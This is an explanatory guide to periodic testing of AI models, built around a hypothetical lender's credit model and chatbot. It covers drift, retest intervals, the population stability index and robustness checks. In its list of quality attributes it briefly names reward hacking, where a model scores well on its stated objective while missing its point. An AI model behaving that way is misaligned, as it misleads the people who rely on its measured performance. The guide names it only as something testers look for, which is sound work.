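# Periodic testing of AI models: resilience, bias, transparency and quality assurance

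## What does periodic testing of an AI model cover?

Periodic testing of an AI model means checking the model before release and then repeatedly while it is in use, both on a schedule and after every significant change. An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into predictions, text or actions. It needs repeated checks because the inputs it receives can come to differ from its training data, which practitioners call drift, and because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Besides accuracy, a full programme covers resilience (whether the service withstands faults and attacks and recovers from them), bias (unjustified differences in the treatment of groups of people), transparency (whether the people who need accurate information about the system can get it) and quality assurance (the procedures that keep the tests sound and make sure somebody acts on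 the results).

A hypothetical lender uses a model to decide 10,000 loan applications a month, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from people in group B. The model estimates the probability that each applicant will fail to repay. Software compares that estimate with a cut-off and approves or declines the loan. Declined applicants can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

### The basic terms

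In the lender's case, the model is the part that produces the estimate. The AI system is the model together with everything that turns the estimate into a decision, including the data feed from the credit bureau, the cut-off, the website and the staff who hear appeals. These parts can fail separately. Suppose the credit bureau renames a field and the lender's software starts reading every applicant's debts as zero. The model still works as before and would pass a test on its own, but the lender approves many loans it should have refused. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, therefore runs its AI Live Testing scheme at the level of the firm that deploys the system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) also puts the training data and the surrounding organisation in scope.

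Testing produces evidence. A lender, for example, runs its model on old loans whose outcomes it already knows and counts the errors. Evaluation judges that evidence against agreed criteria. The lender's risk committee compares the error rate with the limit it set beforehand and decides whether the result is good enough. Assurance gives other people grounds for confidence, as when an outside auditor checks the test and the committee's judgement and reports to the bank that funds the lender. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy, and the UK government defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating, the last of which an in-house test usually lacks.

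Validation means checking that a model is fit for its intended use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) separates it from verification, which checks a model against its written specification. If the lender bought its model from a supplier, the supplier could verify that the model accepts every field specified in the contract. Only someone who knows the lender's customers could validate it, because a model built with data on credit-card holders might meet the contract and still rank van-loan applicants badly. Monitoring is continuous measurement of the live system, such as a dashboard that shows each day's approval rate, whereas a scheduled test has a date and a pass mark.

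Sources define "testing" and "evaluation" differently. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for the UK public sector, says that testing generates evidence and evaluation interprets it, but also that testing concerns the whole system and evaluation the model. These two distinctions can conflict. Counting a model's errors is testing under the first, because it generates evidence, but evaluation under the second, because it concerns the model. NIST uses evaluation as the umbrella term and treats testing as one method among several, such as interviews with users. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was still inviting comments on the definitions in August 2026. If a supplier claims that a model "passed evaluation", readers should find out which sense the supplier meant.

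### Why a software test does not carry over

Every software test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the test has passed. To test a program that computes income tax, for example, the tester runs it on a given salary and compares the result with the known correct answer. This method assumes that the same input always gives the same output and that there is one correct output to compare it with. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that neither assumption holds for machine learning.

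Conventional software tests assume repeatable outputs and a known correct answer. Language models, which generate text, break these assumptions most visibly. Developers who described their work for *Testing the Untestable?* (2025) found that unit tests, which are automated checks of single functions, stopped working well because the same input could give different outputs. A test can pass one day and fail the next with no change to the software. Even if a language model always repeated its outputs, testers would lack an oracle, meaning a reliable way to tell whether an output is correct, because two letters explaining a loan refusal can differ in every sentence and both be right. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds that human labellers may disagree about what counts as a correct answer.

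The lender's model is more predictable and will normally give the same estimate for the same application, but it is hard to tell whether that estimate was right. If the model puts an applicant's risk of default at 5% and the applicant defaults, that one case doesn't show that the model was wrong, because about one in twenty such applicants should default even if the estimate is right. Only a large batch of finished loans can show whether 5% was a good estimate, and the lender never learns whether declined applicants would have defaulted. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes the same situation in AI agents, where correctness is "distributional rather than point-valued".

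So a pass means less for an AI model than for the tax program. It means that the error rate on a sample stayed within a tolerance, with some uncertainty, at the time of the test. It also holds only for conditions like those of the test. Crick (2026) observes in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a prospective user has to ask how far a result on one dataset applies to their own data, workflow and degree of human oversight.

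Testers can work around the missing oracle. The best developed method is metamorphic testing, which three computer scientists proposed in 1998. The tester states how outputs should change when an input changes, without needing to know the right output. For example, if the lender raises an applicant's income and changes nothing else, the estimated risk should not go up. Testers can apply one such rule to any number of applications without labelling them.

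Terragni's group tried this on three language models that are now old, using 36 rules and about 560,000 tests. On average 18% of the tests failed, and the rate reached 80% for individual rules. When the researchers examined 937 of the reported failures by hand, only about 62% were real. The rest were false alarms, for instance because a paraphrase had accidentally changed the meaning of the question. With that many falsealarms, the method is unreliable for judging a single answer. Terragni recommends it for comparing versions of a model, where it works much better because a jump in the failure rate after an update still suggests that something has changed.

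Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software satisfies stated requirements, can be a more rigorous option. The UK government gives the hypothetical example of a bank using it on an updated mortgage model. NIST cautions that such proofs are not generally achievable for large models. A bank might well prove one narrow property of a small scoring model, such as the income rule above, but it could not prove that the model's predictions about people are correct.

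Changes to an AI model are also harder to contain than changes to ordinary software. Retraining a model can change every score at once, whereas a programmer who edits the address form on a website has little reason to recheck the interest calculation. The Australian Government's *Evaluate*, part of its technical standard for AI, therefore calls for more robust regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests to check whether what used to work still does.

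### A map of the full programme

Boban's framework is a convenient overview of everything a testing programme might include. Mibin Boban chairs the Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of test specialists in the UK public sector, and heads quality engineering at the Government Digital Service. According to CDDO's official launch post, *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), the community held a workshop in March 2025 and published a beta version of the framework in June. Reviewers came from the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions, NHS England and the medicines regulator, among others. The framework is intended for people in public bodies that build or buy AI, from product managers to outside auditors.

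The framework is a baseline with no legal force of its own, and departments may adapt it as they like. The Ministry of Justice's *AI governance framework* refers engineering teams to it for their testing requirements. Testers at the NHS Business Services Authority say in *Testing AI* that they are considering a framework of their own based on it.

Boban starts from 11 principles, which in plain words tell testers to:

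1. test in conditions like those of real use;
2. test the quality and diversity of the data;
3. test how the system behaves when it runs unattended;
4. retest whenever the model, its data or its pipeline changes;
5. match the rigour of testing to the possible harm;
6. test whether a decision makes sense, as well as whether it is correct;
7. treat ethical harms as risks, with test cases of their own;
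8. look for behaviour that nobody intended;
9. check that the system fails safely;
10. measure speed, capacity and resilience under load along with accuracy;
11. build quality in from the start of the project.

How much testing a model needs depends mostly on how much it affects people. A tool that corrects typing errors needs only light checks, while a system that determines people's legal position may need an external audit before it is used. A lender's model needs testing closer to that of the legal system because it decides whether people can borrow.

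Next come 21 quality attributes, the properties a tester looks for, in four groups:

- autonomy, fairness, safety, ethical compliance, side effects and reward hacking (scoring well on the stated objective while missing its point), and security;
- transparency, explainability, accountability and compliance;
- functional suitability, performance efficiency, reliability, maintainability and evolution (whether the system improves with experience without breaking what already worked);
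- usability, accessibility, compatibility, portability, adaptability and data correctness.

Bias is listed here under fairness and traced to data correctness, and transparency is listed alongside explainability and accountability. Resilience has no entry of its own. Neither does robustness, a model's ability to keep performing on noisy or hostile inputs, although the launch post names it among the core attributes. A tester has to cover resilience through reliability, security and safety, and through the checks that Boban places just before launch: whether staff can override the system, whether the service can fall back to manual work, and how long a complete shutdown takes. Huo and colleagues report that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects address security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and that most of those concern security.

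Quality assurance in the framework consists of version control, test reports, sign-offs and scheduled retests, which are practices around the model rather than attributes of it. Boban wants a system to "re-earn its safety badge" after each major update or a certain period of time. The framework's figures, such as a maximum gap of 2% between groups, are only examples. Each team has to set its own pass marks, and a team that sets them loosely can follow every principle and still approve a bad model.

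What testers focus on depends on the kind of system. Boban distinguishes four kinds, and lending could involve all of them. A rule-based system follows rules that people wrote, for example that an applicant qualifies with an income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. Testers can try each rule, including edge cases such as an income of exactly £20,000, and be almost certain that the system follows them. For a predictive model like the lender's, testers check data quality, bias and accuracy on cases that developers held back from training. For generative AI, such as a chatbot that explains refusals, they check factual accuracy, harmful content and responses to hostile prompts, and they need human graders for some of this work.

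Agentic AI takes actions on its own. A lending agent, for example, might collect documents, query the credit bureau and approve the loan. A tester who looked only at the final decision would not notice if the agent approved the right person but skipped the identity check. Huo and colleagues argue that tests should therefore cover the agent's trajectory, which is the full record of its reasoning steps, its tool use and the results. For one application with many documents, that record might contain hundreds of calls to other software. Boban considers continuous monitoring and periodic re-validation crucial for agents, and the Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* calls continuous evaluation essential.

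### The lender's first year

Boban divides periodic testing into nine modules. Teams choose among them according to the system and its risk, and the lender would need all nine.

| Module | What the lender tests |
|---|---|
| Data and input validation | Whether records are complete, whether the training data represents both groups, and whether the software rejects impossible values such as a negative income |
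| Functionality | Estimates against the known outcomes of old loans; rules such as "more income, no more risk" |
| Bias and fairness | Approval rates and error rates for group A and group B |
| Explainability and transparency | Whether the reasons in refusal letters match what drove the estimate, and whether a reviewer can reconstruct a past decision |
| Robustness and adversarial testing | Missing or garbled fields; applicants who adjust their answers to get past the cut-off |
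| Performance and efficiency | Response time at the busiest hour |
| System and integration | The whole path from web form to decision letter, including the credit bureau's feed |
| User acceptance and ethical review | Whether staff can understand and overrule a decision, and whether the people responsible will sign it off |
| Continuous monitoring and improvement | Daily approval rates, changes in the applicants' data, complaints and incidents |

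The lender runs the first eight tests before launch and starts monitoring on the day the model goes live. It then repeats the relevant tests on its schedule and after events such as a retrained model, a new credit bureau or a run of complaints.

The lender will find these tests harder to keep up in a quiet year than before launch or after a scandal. An organisation has a testing culture if it still runs the tests then, with no crisis or inspector to prompt it. Lewis Wilson, chief engineer at the Ministry of Justice (2025), describes quality engineering as "a culture of using process, and automation" to make sure that what engineers build works as it should. NIST, in the playbook for its AI risk framework, warns that staff may bypass or ignore risk management where no policy enables consistent testing.

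When HFS Research (2026) surveyed 101 quality and technology leaders at large companies, 49% said they relied on user feedback and incident reports to find problems after deployment. HFS ran the survey with QualiZeal, which sells testing services and so has an interest in finding gaps. The leaders could name several methods, so some of that 49% surely test as well. User feedback is an especially weak signal for a lender, because a declined applicant sees only one decision and can't tell how the model treated other applicants.

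## Why test again, and how often?

Passing a test shows only that a model works under conditions like those of the test. The lender's model can therefore pass before launch and still be approving the wrong people a year later, even if nobody has changed it.

### How a model that passed can later fail

Data drift is a change in a model's inputs. Suppose the lender trained its model mostly on people with salaried jobs, and a price-comparison website then starts sending the lender thousands of self-employed applicants. The model may rank salaried applicants as well as before, but its estimates for the self-employed are poor, so the overall error rate rises with their share of the applications.

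The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change while the applicants stay the same, which is called concept drift. If interest rates rise, a family with the same income, rent and debts as last year's applicants becomes more likely to miss payments, so the model underestimates the risk. Concept drift is harder to notice because every application looks normal. The two kinds of change often occur together. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, describes five models that researchers built to predict the risks of heart surgery from UK records of 2012 to 2019. The models got worse over time, which the researchers attributed to changes in both the data and how much each variable mattered.

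The meaning of a model's input data can change even when the data feed is working properly. A credit model might treat more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new credit company enters the market and looks up the whole population for a marketing campaign, everybody gains an enquiry and looks riskier, even though their finances have not changed (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*).

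Part of the system may belong to another company, which can change it. The lender's chatbot, which explains refusals to customers, runs on a language model rented from a supplier. The supplier can change the model, its safety filters or the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation). In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects users and the supplier does not disclose it. The supplier may not even intend such a change. Three times in 2025, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, got a version with an altered system prompt. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the cases and a bad update for the third.

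Sometimes a lender uses an unchanged model for something new. A model tested only on car loans of up to £15,000 has not been shown to work on £40,000 loans for delivery vans, but the software will still accept the application and return an estimate. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing down the conditions in which an industrial model should perform well, such as an acceptable range for each sensor. A lender could do the same with loan sizes and types of customer, and hold back any application outside those limits.

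Finally, the model's own decisions shape the data used in later tests. Suppose the model overestimates the risk of people who have recently moved to the country, and the lender declines nearly all of them, although most would have repaid. A later test on finished loans will miss this error, because those loans went only to applicants the model rated well. A model retrained on the same loans will repeat the mistake. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off and see whether they repay.

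### How common decay is

The broadest experiment on decay dates from 2022. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They left out datasets with abrupt jumps and made sure that every model predicted well at the start. They then ran 20,000 simulated launches, each time training a model on the year of data before a random date and measuring its error on data from a later date. They divided the later error by the error at the time of training, so a ratio near 1 meant that the model had stayed about as accurate as it was at training.

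The models degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some degraded slowly. Others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, with no particular change in the data to explain the timing. On the same weather data, a simple linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network performed well for about a year and then failed. In a third pattern, the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors grew, which a tester who looks only at averages would miss.

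The 91% includes mild decay as well as collapse, and none of the datasets involved loans, so the lender can't use the figure to predict when its own model will fail. But the model could still get worse even if it starts out accurate and its data stay stable. Vela and colleagues also found errors that rose and fell with the seasons, even in predictions less than an hour ahead. If the lender tested only every June, it wouldn't learn how the model performs in December.

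Recent studies of single applications show models decaying at very different speeds. In *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), a model that predicts which customers a mobile operator is about to lose met its targets for up to about five months. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares ways of training clinical models so that they last. A model trained on a single year of hospital records and tested on another hospital's patients lost 11.5% of its performance within two years, against 2.64% for the method the paper proposes. The method with the slowest decay over eight years, at 1.77%, started with the lowest worst-case accuracy. A buyer should therefore ask how accurate a model is as well as how fast its accuracy declines.

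Retraining on fresh data helps. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month. But retraining needs recent cases with known outcomes, and it can go wrong, for instance when a model loses what it learned from older data. Vela and colleagues note that healthcare and other high-risk industries have often avoided automatic retraining for such reasons. A model that was fair at launch may also not stay fair, because its performance can decay much more for some groups of people than for others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) aims to diagnose this problem.

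### When the supplier changes the model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of how a supplier's models change. It compares how the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, answered the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion questions in March but only 22.1% in June, and it became harder to trick into answering harmful questions.

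*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a widely read reply, showed that the first version of the study did not support many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 was getting worse. All 500 numbers in the study's maths test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics added 500 composite numbers and found that, instead of really checking, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The programs had failed mostly because the June version wrapped them in formatting marks, and the original researchers had not tested whether the code inside was correct.

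Chen and colleagues then revised the study and found that, with the formatting removed, GPT-4's programs had improved from 52% correct to 70%. On a balanced set of 1,000 numbers, accuracy at identifying primes still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This seems to contradict the critics, since a model that always guesses "prime" would get only half of a balanced set right. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. The critics used only composites without small factors, whereas the revised study drew them at random, so many were even or ended in 5, which the March version could spot. James Zou, a co-author of the study, says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving or declining.

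The distinction between ability and behaviour matters less to a business that builds on such a model than it did in that argument. If the lender's software accepts only a bare "yes" and starts receiving "Yes." with a paragraph of explanation, it breaks, however able the model is. A small change in the overall score can also hide many changes in individual answers. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. A tester should therefore compare versions answer by answer.

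These were two openly labelled versions, however, so the study could not show how often suppliers change a model without changing its name. Chauvin and colleagues measured that. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some services return those probabilities with the text. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a supplier serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months, and asked for one token in reply. The probabilities fluctuate a little even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged a change only if the difference was far outside the endpoint's usual range.

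The study found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at one supplier to zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose parameters anyone can download, where customers might have expected the supplier to keep serving the published version. No supplier confirmed a specific change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one, or a new model from new hardware, but the lender can use it as a cheap way to decide when to run a proper test. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for asking the model 100 algebra questions every hour.

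Only 23% of the endpoints that researchers could reach on a large marketplace returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a way to detect changes from the text of the replies alone, and tests it on 131 endpoints.

The lender can't rely on suppliers to announce changes. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model developers on what they disclose after release. Seven published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind a name is the one the developer evaluated. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. One person did the scoring, although a second checked the evidence.

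The study suggests three precautions. Five of the nine developers document model names that stay fixed to one version, and the lender should use such a name where it can. The lender should also retest when it moves to another hosting company, because the same model can behave differently there. Microsoft's Azure, for example, turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not have. Finally, the lender should have permission to test written into its contract, because six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way.

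### Measuring drift with the population stability index

For the loan model itself, the lender's main difficulty is that outcomes arrive late. Banks commonly count a loan as defaulted if the customer misses three payments within twelve months, so a full comparison of estimates with outcomes takes a year. In the meantime they check whether today's applicants still resemble those on whom they built the model. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into bands, by estimated risk or by an input such as income, and adds up over all bands:

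PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. A band whose share has not changed adds nothing. A band that has grown or shrunk always adds a positive amount, because the two factors have the same sign. Suppose the lender's applicants have shifted towards the riskier bands since launch:

| Estimated risk | Old share | New share | Contribution |
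|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |
| Second highest | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Second lowest | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.667) = 0.041 |
| Lowest | 20% | 15% | −0.05 × ln(0.75) = 0.014 |
| **Total** | | | **0.139, or about 0.14** |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues attribute these thresholds to a text by Lewis and call them a rule of thumb that is hard to justify statistically. The thresholds are the same regardless of the number of applicants or bands, though both affect how far the index moves by chance. If nothing has really changed, the index multiplied by the number of applicants roughly follows a chi-square distribution. With the lender's 10,000 applicants a month and four bands, chance alone would push the index above 0.0008 only one time in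 twenty, so 0.14 is a real shift. At a small branch with 100 applicants and ten bands, it would exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time.

Replacing the rule of thumb with a standard significance test creates the opposite problem. In a worked example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The test rejects the hypothesis of no change, although no lender would care about half a percentage point.

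They prefer measures that are easier to interpret. One is the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. The lender's overlap is 85%, so 15% of applicants would have to change bands to restore the old pattern. Another measure, based on effect sizes, is 0.17 for the lender. They treat anything above 0.1 as practically significant, although another convention calls the same shift "small".

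Windmann and colleagues suggest two further measures. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the old and new cumulative shares, which is 15 percentage points here. The Wasserstein distance also measures how far people have moved, which is about a third of a band on average. This is useful because the PSI treats a move to the next band the same as a move from one end of the scale to the other.

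None of these measures shows whether the model has become less accurate. Suppose applicants in the four bands default at rates of 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%, just as the model predicts. After the shift, the expected default rate over all applicants rises from 8.9% to 11.3%. The lender has riskier customers and may want to change its prices, but every individual estimate is still right. If instead the shares stay the same and a recession doubles the default rate in every band, the PSI is zero even though the model now predicts only half the actual default rate in each band.

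In the mobile operator's case, the model's precision (the share of flagged customers who really left) fell sharply in the second test period. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* reports that neither the PSI nor the share of missing data explained the fall. In experiments by Vela and colleagues, models sometimes coped with large drifts in the data and sometimes failed without one, so they conclude that drift alone can't show when to check a model's quality or retrain it.

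The index is still worth computing, because it is available within days and takes almost no effort. A value of 0.14 should prompt the lender to find out what changed, which could be a new advertising campaign, a different credit bureau, or a real change in who needs a loan. The lender should calculate the index for each main input as well as for the final estimate, since two inputs can drift in opposite directions and leave the average risk unchanged.

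### Intervals, triggers and monitoring

A fault that begins between tests stays in place until the next one. If it is equally likely to begin at any time, it lasts half the interval on average. With yearly tests, that is six months, or 60,000 of the lender's decisions. Quarterly tests cut it to about six weeks and 15,000 decisions, and monthly tests to about two weeks and 5,000. A fault that begins just after a test lasts twice as long as the average and affects twice as many decisions.

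These figures hold only if the first test after the fault begins finds it. If each test has an even chance of finding the fault, the average exposure triples, to 45,000 affected decisions with quarterly testing. A perfect test every nine months would do as well, so the lender may gain more from a better test than from a more frequent one.

The case for frequent tests is even weaker when outcomes take a long time to appear. If a fault shows up only in defaults over twelve months, quarterly testing finds it after 13.5 months on average and yearly testing after 18. The lender would do better to look for earlier signs, such as the share of new customers who miss their first or second payment. These signs are a rougher measure than default, but they are available within weeks.

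Against this stands the cost of testing. Suppose that a full test costs the lender £7,500, that a serious fault occurs once every two years, and that a fault costs £4 per decision, or £40,000 a month:

| Interval | Tests per year | Expected cost of faults per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | £7,500 | £120,000 | £127,500 |
| Quarterly | £30,000 | £30,000 | £60,000 |
| Monthly | £90,000 | £10,000 | £100,000 |

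With these invented figures, quarterly testing is the cheapest. In general, the best interval in years is the square root of 2C ÷ (F × D), where C is the cost of one test, F is the number of faults per year and D is the damage a fault would do if it lasted a year. Because of the square root, a model that can do four times as much damage needs testing twice as often.

This arithmetic underlies risk tiers, the classes that organisations assign to their systems by possible harm. A tool that corrects spelling in the lender's letters might need testing once a year. US bank regulators also took a risk-based approach in their April 2026 guidance, in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The formula leaves out harm that the lender doesn't pay for, such as harm to a family it wrongly refuses a loan, so it gives the longest interval the lender could defend.

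Very short intervals between tests also make the results less reliable. Among 100 loans with a 5% risk of default, the lender should expect five defaults, but nine would not be very surprising even with a perfect model. A weekly test on so few loans would mostly measure luck. Repeated tests also produce false alarms. If a sound model fails a given test 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve monthly tests is 46%.

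The lender can test as soon as it knows that something has changed, without waiting for the next scheduled test. A trigger is an event that prompts an immediate test, such as a change to the model, its data or its pipeline. Triggers are efficient because they focus testing where a fault is most likely, but somebody has to notice the event. A retrained model is easy to notice, but the lender isn't notified when its customers' finances start to worsen.

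Abraham and Bucknall propose that the response should depend on the kind of change. A large shift in a model's scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require new documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt would go into a public log. They wrote this for suppliers and regulators and leave the exact thresholds open. They also warn that a supplier could tune its model to the fixed prompts while its behaviour drifted elsewhere. Because the lender would bear the consequences of a bad component change, it should rerun at least its basic tests whenever a component changes, rather than rely on the log entry.

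Continuous monitoring between tests can catch a broken data feed within a day, when only about 330 decisions have gone wrong. But it covers only what the lender can measure immediately. The approval rate might stay at its usual level while the model approves the wrong people, and the lender needs a scheduled test on finished loans to find that out.

### A schedule for the lender

The loan model belongs in a high tier, and the following schedule combines all three approaches.

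| When | What the lender checks |
|---|---|
| Every day | Approval rate, missing or impossible values, applications outside the model's intended range, and a small fixed set of prompts for the chatbot |
| Every month | PSI and overlap for the estimate and each main input, and early missed payments compared with earlier customers |
| Every quarter | All earlier tests again, accuracy on newly finished loans, and results for group A and group B separately |
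| Every year | A full validation by people who did not build the model, including its intended use, pass marks and the schedule itself |
| Before any planned change | The quarterly tests, on the old and new versions side by side, whenever the lender retrains the model, moves the cut-off, adds a data source or offers a new type of loan |
| Within a week of an unplanned event | The tests that bear on the event, after a supplier's update, a serious complaint, an unexplained alarm or a sudden change in the economy |

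The quarterly and yearly rows resemble the quarterly regression tests and yearly audit that *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* gives only as examples. There is no strong evidence that three months is the right interval for loan models in general. The choice here is based on the lender's volume of decisions and on guesses about costs and fault rates.

The lender should decide in advance how to respond to each check. If the PSI is above 0.1, a named analyst might have five working days to explain the shift. If early missed payments also exceed their limit, the lender would bring the quarterly test forward and send borderline applications to staff until it has the result. If the daily check finds that every applicant's debts are recorded as zero, the lender should stop automatic approvals the same day.

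The lender should also expect to change the schedule. It knows least about how the model behaves in the first months after launch, so it makes sense to run the quarterly tests monthly until the model has passed a few times. After two years, the lender will have its own record of how many faults occurred, how long each lasted and which check found it, and it can use that record to replace the guesses in the formula.

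## How is resilience tested?

Robustness is how well a model handles difficult inputs, and resilience is how well the whole system copes with failure. The lender could have either without the other. It would have a robust model but not a resilient system if the model coped well with misspelt employers and missing payslips, but nobody on the staff knew how to approve a loan by hand when the software went down. A second lender might have a model that goes wrong on almost any unusual application, but also software that spots these applications and sends them to staff, who can also restore last month's version within ten minutes. Its customers are fairly safe, at least while unusual applications are rare.

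Some failures arise only when the parts of a system interact. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and does the wrong thing, although no single component appears to have failed.

### Disturbing the inputs

The simplest robustness test is to damage some data and run the model again. The lender could take old loans with known outcomes and blank out the income on a growing share of them. To score the model, it pairs customers who defaulted with customers who repaid and counts how often the model gave the defaulter the higher risk. Pure guessing would get half of the pairs right. The results might look like this:

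| Incomes missing | Pairs ranked correctly | Advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30 points |
| 10% | 79% | 29 points |
| 30% | 75% | 25 points |
| 50% | 65% | 15 points |

Windmann and colleagues recommend plotting such results as a severity–performance curve, which shows how much missing data the lender can tolerate. A common summary is the score under disturbance divided by the normal score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio, capped at 1, for AI agents. The ratio can mislead here, because with half the incomes missing it is 0.81, which sounds tolerable even though the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

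The damage should resemble the gaps and errors found in real applications. Self-employed applicants are more likely to lack payslips, so the lender should blank their incomes more often than other people's. It should also test mistakes that applicants make, such as entering a yearly income in the box for monthly income, which multiplies the figure by twelve.

Unfamiliar data needs a different test, because nothing is wrong with the records. The lender can train a copy of the model without any van loans, then test the copy on them. The result gives some idea of how the model will handle the next new type of customer. The lender can also split its ordinary test results by type of applicant and report the worst score as well as the average. A model that ranks 80% of all pairs correctly might rank only 68% correctly among the self-employed. With many small groups, though, one will look bad by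 chance. Besides accuracy, the lender should measure how many of the unfamiliar applications its software flags as unfamiliar and sends to staff.

For the chatbot, testers reword questions without changing their meaning. "Can I appeal?" and "How do I get somebody to look at this again?" should lead to the same advice. Rabanser and colleagues wrote five rewordings of each instruction and divided the models' accuracy on the rewordings by their accuracy on the originals. The 15 models they tested differed widely in how much accuracy they lost. Testers should check the rewordings by hand, because some may change the meaning.

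Rewording is a special case of metamorphic testing, which doesn't require knowing the right output. Some metamorphic rules require the output to stay the same. For example, if the lender lists an applicant's three debts in a different order, the estimated risk should not change. Other rules give a direction, such as the rule that a higher income should not raise the risk. The basic measure is the violation rate, the share of cases that break the rule. If the lender raises 10,000 incomes by 10% and the estimated risk goes up in 120 cases, the violation rate is 1.2%. The lender should also check how large the violations are, because a rise of 0.01 percentage points is probably harmless unless it pushes an applicant over the cut-off.

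Metamorphic tests need to be paired with an accuracy test, because a useless model that gives every applicant a risk of 5% would satisfy both rules.

All of these disturbances are accidental. An attacker searches for the worst possible input, so a model that withstands random errors can still fail under attack. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measures, and Windmann and colleagues prefer realistic faults because finely crafted attacks rarely occur in industrial practice. A lender has more reason to worry about attacks, since applicants can gain money by getting past the cut-off. It can give a separate team a fixed amount of time to attack a copy of the system, then record how many attempts changed a decision and how many of those the monitoring detected.

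### Getting it right every time

Because a language model's answers can vary, testers ask it the same question repeatedly. If a chatbot is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right on ten tries in a row only about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). But a chatbot that always answers 97 out of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other three wrong also scores 97%, and it will be right on all ten tries for 97% of the questions.

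Real models fall between these extremes. Failures cluster because part of the cause usually lies in the question, such as an ambiguous date or a half-hidden object in a photograph, and that cause is still there on the next try. The lender needs to know which kind of error it has, because it can reduce random errors by asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. If the model makes the same error every time, every customer who asks that question gets the same wrong answer, and asking again makes the answer look more trustworthy.

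*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but require the same skill. Four people tried each original, and the researchers kept it only if at least three solved it.

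They then put every question to 18 models six times. From the six answers they calculated the chance that four of them, picked at random, would all be right. This is a demanding measure, since a single wrong answer out of six cuts the chance to one third. The strictest score requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in a row. These are the five best models on that score:

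| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
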